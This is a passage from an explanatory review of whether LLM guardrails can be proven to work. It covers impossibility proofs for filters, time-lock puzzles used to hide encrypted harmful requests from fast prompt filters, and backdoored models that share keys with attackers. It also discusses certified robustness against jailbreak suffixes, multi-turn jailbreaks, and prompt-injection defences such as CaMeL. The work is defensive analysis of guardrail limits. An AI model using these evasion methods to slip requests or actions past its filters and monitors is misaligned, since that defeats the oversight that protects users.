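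Suppose that n is a million and that the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x. We could then write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs in order of length, stops at the first proof the checker accepts, and prints that proof's x. Most of this program stays the same whatever n is. If that part takes 10,000 bits and writing the number one million takes another 20, the whole program has 10,020 bits. It prints a string, even though the checker accepted a proof that no program of a million bits or fewer can print that string. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't accept such a proof for any x, even though the statement is true for infinitely many x.

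From this Vassilev concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy".

### Does a jailbreak follow?

Vassilev's proof does not show that every guardrail can be broken. Its unprovable statement is about how long a program has to be to print x, which a filter never needs to work out. Before the proof, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a statement, that x is a prompt that is unacceptable under the policy. If no checker could establish that, a filter might well fail. But the proof uses the statement about program length, and it takes x from the set of prompts that the policy blocks, so none of the prompts in the argument gets through.

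A filter that refuses every prompt is a simple counterexample to Vassilev's conclusion. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, and for some prompts the checker can't prove that the prompt's shortest program is longer than n. But no prompt evades the filter, so Vassilev's conclusion is false here and can't follow from the theorem.

That filter is too extreme to be practical, but the email assistant could have a less extreme one that blocks every message containing a digit. There are infinitely many such messages, most of them without any pattern, and the filter catches them all by reading each message once. Developers can also set a filter to block whatever it can't prove is acceptable, so an unprovable statement leads to a refusal rather than a leak.

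Another difficulty is that the proof's search program must contain a perfect test of whether the policy blocks a prompt, because it has to go through every prompt in Γ up to a given length. Taken literally, the proof presupposes something very close to the perfect filter that Vassilev concludes is impossible.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, which names Vassilev's work as a key inspiration, avoids this difficulty. Hasan considers records of an AI system's behaviour, each containing an input, an output and a policy. P(x) means that record x complies with its policy, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan proves that, for any sound proof system and any large enough n, the system can't prove

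P(x) and K(x) > n

for any x. The search program now only has to go through proofs, so it doesn't need a test for compliance.

That proof is sound, but Hasan also concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above some level of complexity. This doesn't follow, for the same reason that Vassilev's conclusion doesn't. A verifier that can't prove an output is both compliant and that complex may still be able to prove it is compliant. If the policy is that outputs must contain no digits, a verifier can confirm that every compliant output complies, even when it can't prove how complex the output is. Hasan sensibly recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance, but if the stronger conclusion were right, some compliant outputs would have no such proof.

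Vassilev offers a second theorem for real systems, whose context windows are finite. Part of its proof covers the case in which short programs can print every blocked prompt. The statement about program length is then false, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't accept a proof of it. But a checker is supposed to reject proofs of false statements, and the theorem promises a true statement that has no proof, so this case doesn't satisfy it. Finite context windows also give a general reason to doubt that any such theorem could rule out a perfect filter. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a list with the right verdict for each would be a perfect filter. Such a list is logically possible, although nobody could ever have the resources to write it.

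Vassilev supports his practical conclusion better with a separate argument than with his proof. He argues that human language is endlessly ambiguous while any set of rules is finite. The same request can come from a historian, a student or a criminal, and the context may not show which. This argument rests on observation, and the attacks by Nasr and colleagues on 12 published defences are good evidence for it, at least for guardrails that have to interpret language. Vassilev also points out that his proof doesn't show attackers how to break a guardrail, and that new rules can make attacks harder. He recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates and preparing to recover quickly after a break, all of which make sense even without the theorem.

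NIST quotes his claim as "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust". On a charitable reading, he might mean that no guardrail can block every harmful prompt while letting every harmless one through. This is true for some policies, but it needs the additional assumption that no algorithm can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

### Prompts that a fast filter can't tell apart

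Cryptographers have a better-founded result about filters that must let harmless prompts through. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) is about an LLM that its users don't trust and a filter that checks each prompt before the model receives it. The filter must accept harmless prompts with high probability. They require this explicitly to rule out a filter that refuses everything. The filter must also be much faster than the model, as filters usually are, because one that costs as much to run as the model doubles the total cost.

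Their proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which the cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, and extra computers don't speed up the solution. A toy version is to start with 3, square it ten times, and after each step keep only the remainder on division by 77. The results are

9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4

so the solution is 4. Each step needs the result of the one before, which is why ten people can't share the work.

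The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 3 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Euler's theorem lets the maker replace this exponent with its remainder on division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, so the solution is the remainder of 3^4 = 81 on division by 77, which is also 4.

Anyone can factor 77, and the sequence above soon repeats itself. A real puzzle uses a number n that is the product of two enormous primes, and asks for

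r^(2^t) mod n

with a very large t. If t is a billion, a solver without the primes has to do a billion squarings in a row. With an n of 2,000 bits, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications.

Ball and colleagues use the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. They hide the puzzle and the encrypted request in ordinary-looking text. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices between words. The encrypted material looks random to anyone without the key, so it can replace those choices and produce a prompt that the program might have written anyway.

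The model in their proof has instructions to look for such puzzles. It recovers the hidden material, does the t squarings, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter with time for only a small fraction of those squarings can't recover the request. Ball and colleagues prove that, if time-lock puzzles exist, the filter can't even tell these prompts from innocent ones. Cryptographers commonly assume they do, though nobody has proved it. A large quantum computer would break the version based on squaring, but cryptographers have since built time-lock puzzles on a different problem that may withstand such an attack.

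So there are models that no fast prompt filter can protect. But Ball and colleagues specially constructed theirs, and they acknowledge that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". A normal LLM doesn't solve a billion-step puzzle hidden in the word choices of an ordinary message. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have often led to real attacks, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The comparison is limited, because the Ethereum flaw was already in contracts that people were using, while somebody would have to build this one into a model.

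The theorem matters most when the model's developer might be malicious. A company that buys access to a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, and screens prompts with a filter that runs faster than the model, can't rely on the filter to catch everything the supplier might have hidden. Ball and colleagues prove even stronger results for a model that cooperates with attackers. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model publishes a key that attackers can use to encrypt messages to it, then no practical filter can recognise the harmful prompts, even if it is slower than the model. These results need weaker cryptographic assumptions because the key, rather than the puzzle, prevents the filter from recognising the prompts.

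The theorem doesn't provide a way to attack an email assistant whose developer is honest. It does give a reason to worry when a model is much more capable than its filter, since the model may understand something the filter can't. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model are not enough for safety. Anthropic's production classifiers don't fit the theorem's definition of a filter, because they begin with a probe that uses the guarded model's internal activations. Many products also check the model's output, which could catch harmful text if the model decrypted a hidden request and answered it openly.

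### Can a filter on the output do better?

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters. For every LLM, they construct a second one that produces harmful outputs which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They again assume that time-lock puzzles exist.

This result relies on an unusual definition of harm, though it sounds more damaging than the result on prompts. In the proof, a "harmfulness oracle" that neither the model nor the filter can consult decides which outputs are harmful. Ball and colleagues define the oracle so that it solves a puzzle hidden in the output and judges the message inside. Solving the puzzle would take exponentially longer than running the model, but they describe the oracle as a verdict by nature, not as a program that anyone runs. The output is harmful by definition, though a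 person who received it might see only ordinary text.

They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. They worry about cases such as a long business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain kinds of customers, where the harm might become clear only after the company has carried out the plan. That worry is reasonable for more capable models, but it doesn't apply to a rule against sending mail to an address outside the address book, because a program can check that by looking at the address.

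A filter that can rewrite prompts instead of just rejecting them doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ball and colleagues connect this case to watermarks, hidden marks that identify text as the work of a particular model. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden instruction can survive a filter limited to that kind of editing.

### Programs that nobody can clear in advance

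An agent that writes and runs code raises another problem, because harmless-looking code may do something forbidden after running for a long time. Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that reads each program an agent submits and decides whether it may run. Programs can run for any length of time but must never perform a certain forbidden action. The gatekeeper must support each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

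The difficulty goes back to Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program D always gave the right answer. Someone could write a second program that runs D on the second program's own code, then runs forever if D predicts it will stop, and stops if D predicts it will run forever. D is wrong either way, so no such D exists. Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

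Anyone can confirm that a program breaks the rule by running it until it performs the forbidden action, but no gatekeeper can eventually confirm every safe program and never confirm an unsafe one. For any program M, one can write a new program that runs M silently and then performs the forbidden action. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops. Such a gatekeeper would therefore confirm every case in which M never stops, and running M would confirm every case in which it does. Together, the two methods would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

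Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden action if it finds a counterexample. The program is short and easy to read, but it is safe only if the conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he published the example in November 2026. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10^18. In his simulation, the program passed a million-step test covering every even number up to about two million. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below a million, failed at step 1,001.

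A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would clear this program, but the theorem is that no single method can clear every safe program. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for evidence of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A method that never clears an unsafe program can't clear this one, so the search goes on forever and the program remains harmless. The program is only slightly longer than the method's rules. He built such a program for each of four simple methods. None of the methods cleared its program, and none of the programs did anything forbidden in 100,000 steps.

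Other rules are even harder to check. One requires a program to publish the same report whatever a secret memo contains. If the program has published a line in a run with one version of the memo and nothing yet in a run with another, it may have leaked the secret or it may just be slow. Another rule requires that every customer eventually get an answer. No finite record can show that all future customers will get one, or that a customer who is still waiting never will.

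| Rule | Can a method confirm every violation? | Can a method confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged over a fixed number of steps and requests | Yes | Yes, but slowly |

### What a time limit costs

Real agents rarely get unlimited time. If a program may run for only T steps, the gatekeeper can run it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and see whether it breaks the rule. Whether the program breaks the rule within its time limit is therefore always decidable. Ideally, the gatekeeper would reach the right verdict faster by reading the code instead of running it.

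Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can always tell, well before a program's time limit, whether the program will perform a forbidden action. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code, then performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "permit" and does nothing if the verdict is "forbid". Any verdict that arrives well before the time limit is therefore wrong. A gatekeeper that is always right must spend about as long checking this program as it would take to run it.

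He tested eight gatekeepers against such programs, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated the program for the whole period was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the period and one that looked for the forbidden instruction in the code.

This also weakens the reply that the halting problem doesn't apply to real computers because they are finite. A program with 100 bits of memory can be in 2^100 states, and might pass through most of them before it does anything forbidden. An always-correct gatekeeper could need about 10^30 steps for some such programs, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

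Few ordinary programs behave like this. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths, and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Most of those broke the rule within the first six steps. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs and a 128-step test missed none.

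These results alone could mislead a developer into thinking that 128 steps are enough. The Goldbach program would pass a 128-step test whether the conjecture is true or false, and an attacker could easily write a program that waits until step 129. As with random emails to the assistant, a random sample of programs reveals little about one designed to get through.

Longer tests also didn't remove every error. For the rule about secrets, a test that compared the two reports after a fixed number of steps still rejected up to 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on the number of steps. At 4,096 steps, it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each published the same endless report in both cases but at different speeds, so one copy was always longer when the test stopped.

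### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper doesn't have to give the right verdict on every program to be useful. Pérez-Acle calls the set of programs that it must admit O, the set of all permitted programs P, and the set that it actually admits A. The gatekeeper does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

which means that it admits everything it has to and nothing forbidden. He proves that a gatekeeper can do this, and always reach a verdict, exactly when some set A between O and P is decidable. If O includes every safe program, no such set exists. If O is smaller, one often does.

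For example, the email assistant's developer might decide that the assistant only needs programs that add up a column of numbers. A gatekeeper could admit only programs that match a fixed template for this. It would refuse many safe programs, but it would never admit one that sends mail. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, similarly admits only programs it can prove safe.

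The drawback of such a policy is the useful work it refuses. Pérez-Acle measured this on simplified models of programs with only a few possible states, where he could determine whether each model was safe. A gatekeeper that refused any model containing the forbidden action never admitted an unsafe one. It admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

His results concern a precisely specified action in programs that can perform any computation. They apply to an agent that writes unrestricted code, but not directly to an assistant that can only choose among six tools. Under the theorem, it is still possible to run a program that hasn't been cleared and block the forbidden action when the program attempts it.

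### What a guardrail has to give up

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out when a perfect output filter can exist. They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and call a filter sound if it blocks all of them and exact if it also passes everything else. They note that a filter that blocks every output is sound. They prove that if a model can produce every finite string, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

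An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the filter. Conversely, suppose that an exact filter exists. To find out whether a string is forbidden, we can search through prompts and random choices until the model produces that string, then check whether the filter blocks it. The filter and the search together decide the policy, so an undecidable policy can't have an exact filter.

With an undecidable policy, every filter also makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a developer could correct it with a list of exceptions and get an exact filter. A sound filter therefore has to block infinitely many permitted outputs. This is the true result closest to Vassilev's claim, but the developer can still choose which mistakes to accept.

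Whether a policy is decidable depends on its definition. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that ever perform a harmful action is not, for the same reason that Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper fails. Amer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide which messages would lead a recipient to do harm, but only for an imaginary recipient who carries out every instruction exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They warn that this isn't a theorem about persuading people, and that an agent doesn't become such a recipient just because it reads documents.

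Real models also have a maximum output length, so an exact filter exists in principle for each one. Even without such a limit, the theorem sets no minimum average error rate. For any set of ordinary users, there is a sound filter that blocks less than 1% of the permitted outputs they would get. It lets through only the permitted outputs on a finite list that covers more than 99% of use. Amer and colleagues add that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can construct such filters in general.

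These results rule out guardrails that are general, exact and light on compute all at once, but they still allow useful ones. The filter that blocks digits is exact and needs little compute, but it enforces only one narrow rule. A sandbox that runs every program to its time limit is general and exact, but it uses as much compute as the program itself. Learned filters are general and need little compute, but they block some harmless content and let some harmful content through, and attackers can look for these mistakes.

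A low error rate among ordinary users doesn't limit the damage from attackers, as Amer and colleagues show with a simple bound. Suppose an attacker is behind a share α of all uses, gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ each time. The average loss per use is then at least

α × σ × λ

If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time and does $1 million of damage each time, the expected damage is at least $5 per use, however well the filter works for everyone else. A sound filter reduces σ to zero.

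Soundness also has drawbacks. Amer and colleagues object to treating a refusal as automatically safe, because the blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy. Their example is a security tool that withholds an unfamiliar method somebody needs to recognise a vulnerability. They present this as a possibility, not something they have observed, but anyone considering a very restrictive filter for medical or security work should take it into account.

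For agents, a restrictive guardrail can sometimes avoid this trade-off. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can be exact if the forbidden actions are listed and the monitor sees every action before it happens and can stop it. The address-book rule works this way, since it checks each recipient when the assistant tries to send mail and doesn't have to predict what the model will do. But if the harm comes from what a message means, as when the assistant tells its user that a fraudulent invoice is genuine, the monitor has to judge the text before delivering it, and the limits on filters apply again.

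## Can a model's resistance to attack be certified?

No proof is likely to show that a learned filter stops every attack, but a proof can cover a smaller class of attacks. Researchers in certified robustness take one input and prove that no change of a defined kind and size can alter a classifier's classification of it. The computed bound, called a certificate, covers every attack in that class, including any not yet invented.

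### Randomised smoothing

The best-known method comes from image recognition. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) had a classifier label many copies of a picture, each with random noise added to every pixel, and took the most common label as the final one.

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the winning one goes to a share p_A of the noisy copies. The final label then stays the same under any change to the picture smaller than

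R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1. A change of size 1 could turn one black pixel white or alter 1,000 pixels by about 3% each. In a normal distribution, a share p_A of values lies below the point that is Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations above the mean. If σ is 0.5 and p_A is 99%, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

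The formula works because the noisy copies of a slightly altered picture overlap heavily with those of the original. If an attacker makes a change of size δ, the winning label's share can fall no lower than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ)

In the example, after a change of size 1, at least 63% of the copies still get the same label, so it remains the most common one. At size 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so the certificate covers no larger change. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside, so it applies to networks of any size.

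Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each input. They used a lower confidence bound, which kept the chance of a wrong certificate to at most 0.1%.

Red-teamers also draw samples, but their results don't give a guarantee because real attackers can choose different inputs. In randomised smoothing, the defender chooses the noise and the attacker can't influence the draw. The defender only needs the sample to measure how the classifier behaves under that noise, and the theorem covers any change the attacker makes to the input within the radius.

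The 0.1% applies to each certificate separately, so a developer who issues 1,000 certificates should expect up to one of them to be wrong.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute. The noise also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, to 67% at the setting used for radius 0.5 and 44% at the setting used for radius 3.

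### Erasing the attack

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method for prompts, called erase-and-check. At the time, attack programs could get past a model's safety training by adding a string of gibberish to the end of a harmful request. Erase-and-check removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the guardrail blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

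If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so a filter that flags the original will also catch the attack, whatever the attacker added. The detection rate under attack therefore can't be lower than the filter's rate on unaltered harmful prompts, and Kumar and colleagues could certify it without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 requests. By the rule of three, the DistilBERT result is compatible with missing up to 2.5% of similar requests.

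Nobody could test every 20-token suffix one by one, but erase-and-check covers them all with 21 runs of the filter. The cost rises steeply if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere, as these figures for a prompt that is 120 tokens long on arrival show:

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 2,211 |
| Anywhere, separately | about 3.7 × 10^22 |

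The checks in the last row would take more than a million years at a billion per second. Even on short prompts, the DistilBERT version took 28 seconds to check every way of removing up to six tokens.

Checking each extra version also adds a chance of blocking a harmless prompt. For example, "How do I kill a process on my laptop?" looks much more harmful when shortened to "How do I kill". When erasing up to 20 tokens from the end, the filter let through 97% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. But ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and they averaged about 14 tokens, so the false-alarm rate on real emails could be quite different.

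### Smoothing a prompt filter

More recent certificates cover attackers who replace tokens as well as those who add them. In one method, the guardrail makes many copies of a prompt, hides each token with probability β, and has a filter judge what remains. If an attacker has changed d tokens, all of them are hidden in a share β^d of the copies, which then look exactly like copies of the original. In the worst case, the attack fools the filter on all the others. If the filter flags a share p_A of the original's copies, it must still flag at least

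p_A − (1 − β^d)

of the altered prompt's copies. With β at 10%, p_A at 99.9% and two changed tokens, that is only 0.9%. A majority vote would let the prompt through, so the guardrail has to block prompts even when very few of their copies look harmful.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) set the threshold at 0.0046%, or about one copy in 22,000, and certified filters built from GPT-4o and the open model Llama-3-8B on 50 harmful prompts. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to LLaVA-Guard, a filter that judges text and images together, which matters for cases such as a hateful meme whose caption and picture are each harmless alone.

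The table gives results for a closely related method, which replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them.

| Filter | What the attacker may do to the text | Average certified limit | Filter runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Replace tokens anywhere | 2.02 tokens | 1 million |
| Llama-3-8B | Replace tokens anywhere | 1.54 tokens | 1 million |
| Llama-3-8B | Replace tokens after the first ten | 6.41 tokens | 1 million |
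| LLaVA-Guard | Add tokens at the end | 3.07 tokens | 10,000 |
| LLaVA-Guard | Replace tokens anywhere | 0.33 tokens | 10,000 |

These certificates are small and expensive to compute. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a million copies of a 16-token prompt would cost $128, not counting the filter's instructions. Delattre and colleagues needed about 500 seconds per input on an H100, a high-end AI chip. A faster version took 44 seconds but produced smaller certificates.

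Delattre and colleagues' averages cover only the 100 of their 400 examples for which at least one method could certify something. Chen and colleagues found that raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average certified limit to zero in the configurations they checked. They chose their threshold using harmless prompts and caution that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

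Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report a far larger certificate, an average of 14.6 tokens for Llama-3-8B after about 450 hours of GPU time, but their proof doesn't support it. The method shows the model copies of the input with 30% of the tokens hidden in each, then takes a majority vote. If ρ is the share of copies in which every changed token is hidden, the theorem requires the winning verdict to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the threshold derived in the proof is 2(1 − ρ). For a single changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the theorem's threshold is 0.4 and the proof's is 1.4. A lead can't exceed 1, so the proof doesn't certify even one changed token at this setting. The defence did reduce one attack program's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, but that is a test result rather than a guarantee.

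Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. If each altered copy independently has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, a vote of ten copies stops it 99% of the time, but this falls to 3% if the chance is 20%. The original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this assumption with a probability of failure based on data from two known attack methods. This is more realistic, but the guarantee no longer covers the worst case, because a new attack may behave differently.

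### Meaning is not a distance in tokens

A certificate based on the number of changed tokens can be both too broad and too narrow. A filter certified to flag "How do I steal a car?" after any one-word change would also have to flag "How do I wash a car?"

Chen and colleagues conclude from this that if changing K tokens is enough to remove a request's harmful meaning, a filter that always judges meaning correctly can't have a certificate larger than K − 1. They estimated by hand that this limit averages 2.12 tokens for their 50 prompts. The GPT-4o filter's certificate already averages 2.02 tokens, so better mathematics or more computing power could increase it only slightly for short requests like these without making the filter block harmless ones.

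An attacker can also change every token and keep the meaning. Someone who wants a fraudulent invoice can reword the request, translate it into Welsh or spread it over four innocent-looking messages, and none of these versions is within two tokens of the original. If the filter flags the Welsh version too, a certificate could cover prompts close to it. But a version that the filter misses has no useful certificate, and the attacker needs only one such version. The 92% for erase-and-check has the same weakness, because it was measured on one list of plainly worded requests and an attacker can start from a request that isn't on it.

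In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested the erase-and-check defence with 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts were fluent text, such as role-play, with no gibberish to erase. On average, they succeeded 13.33% of the time without the defence and 13.16% with it, whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

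This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only harmful requests that the filter would recognise without the added tokens. The comparison is also noisy. On DeepSeek-R1, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% with the defence. Erase-and-check as Kumar and colleagues designed it can only block prompts, so randomness or judging errors probably affected the results.

Pratap and colleagues also split requests over four turns, with a monitor reading the whole conversation. The attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time, and the monitor raised an alarm in only about 12% of the successful ones. All six models were vulnerable, including four that had refused all single-message attacks even without defenses.

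Certificates of this kind are even less suited to prompt injection. A stranger who emails the assistant writes the whole message, so it can differ by more than a few tokens from any message the filter would catch.

### Is a narrow certificate still useful?

Supporters of certification reply that a model should withstand small changes to its input. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) calls this a minimal requirement for security-critical uses of image classifiers and similar models, and argues that certification ends the cycle of new attacks and new defences. That is right for the attacks a certificate covers. According to Kumar and colleagues, gibberish suffixes of 20 tokens got past GPT-3.5's guardrails up to 84% of the time. With erase-and-check, every suffix of that length fails on any request that the filter reliably recognises, including suffixes from attack programs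 that nobody has written yet. Red-teamers can then spend their time on other attacks.

How much a certificate against suffixes helps depends on what else the attacker can do. If rewording a request is as easy as adding a suffix, blocking every suffix barely makes an attack harder. The certificate is more useful against people who copy a published attack and add a few words to get past an exact-match filter. They would have to write something new, which many of them may not be able to do.

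Failed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, and a certificate can correct that impression. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B with 20-token suffixes while a smoothing defence randomly altered its input. The attack failed 82% of the time, but the certificate for a Llama-3-8B filter covers only about six replaced tokens. The researchers suspect that working attacks still exist and that the randomness makes them harder to find. The true limit could be anywhere above the certified one, but a developer who relied only on the attack results would probably overestimate it.

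Progress has been slow even on this narrow problem. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to small, bounded changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and argue that the problems language models raise are harder even to define. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) worry about what users expect when they hear that robustness is "guaranteed". A vendor could truthfully advertise a prompt filter as "certified against adversarial attacks" even if the certificate covered only attacks that replace at most two tokens.

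## Can the software around the model guarantee what the model cannot?

Certificates aim to keep a model's judgement correct when an attacker changes its input. Another approach assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limits what a fooled model can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a damaging action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they describe six more limited designs. Five of them could protect the email assistant from planted instructions:

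| Pattern | What the assistant does | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks commands from a fixed list and never reads the results | Nothing |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes its tool calls before opening any mail | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Uses a separate model on each message, which may only answer "invoice" or "not an invoice" | How the assistant treats that one message |
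| Dual LLM | Gives one model the tools and has another, without tools, read the mail | The text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | Writes a program for the task before opening any mail | The data that the program handles |

The sixth design deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer, for cases where the user may be the attacker.

None of these designs needs a model to recognise an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for them informally and acknowledge that they limit what an agent can do. An action selector can't summarise a message, because it never reads one. An assistant that plans in advance can't carry out a request like "do whatever Tom asks in his email". But they expect planning in advance to limit an email assistant only slightly, since untrusted mail should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes.

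### CaMeL

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), it implements the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and send the summary to Maria. With CaMeL, the assistant would work like this:

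1. A planning model sees the request and a list of tools, but no messages. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, asks a second model for a summary and sends the result to Maria.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and records where each came from and who may read it.
3. The second model, which has no tools, writes the summary. The interpreter attaches the records for all the messages to it.
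4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, such as whether Maria may read everything that went into the summary.

If one of the messages contains hidden instructions to forward the user's tax return, those instructions never reach the planning model. The second model might follow them, but it can only return text, and the program has no step that opens the tax return. The attacker can still change the summary Maria reads.

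*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a new branch. For example, when a user asks the assistant to delete a meeting if Tom has cancelled, a forged message from Tom could get the meeting deleted.

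The guarantee assumes that the interpreter works correctly and that the user's request is safe. If a user pastes text from a malicious website into the request, that text goes directly to the planning model. Control-flow integrity also doesn't stop an attacker from changing the contents or recipient of a planned email if these come from untrusted text. Preventing this depends on the policies, which somebody has to write, and on accurate records of where data came from.

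### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks, as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found a much larger loss when they ran it on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Model | No defence | With CaMeL |
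|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% |

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and judged CaMeL the most effective overall, but agents using it also completed the fewest ordinary tasks on four of the five models. The newest model in their table did best, completing about two thirds as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, while GPT-4o-mini completed about two fifths as many. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that this loss tends to shrink as models become more capable, and that it is modest for the strongest ones, probably because it is hard to write a complete plan without seeing any of the data.

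It is harder still for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote out in advance what to do if, for example, a cookie banner appeared or a page failed to load. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. With this design, the strongest models kept at most 57% of their normal performance.

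The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. An attacker who fools the model that reads the screen can steer the agent into a harmful branch that is already in the plan. A policy can block an email to a stranger, but it's hard to write one for clicks because the same click might close a banner or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defence against this kind of steering will be probabilistic.

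### Safe agents in an unsafe team

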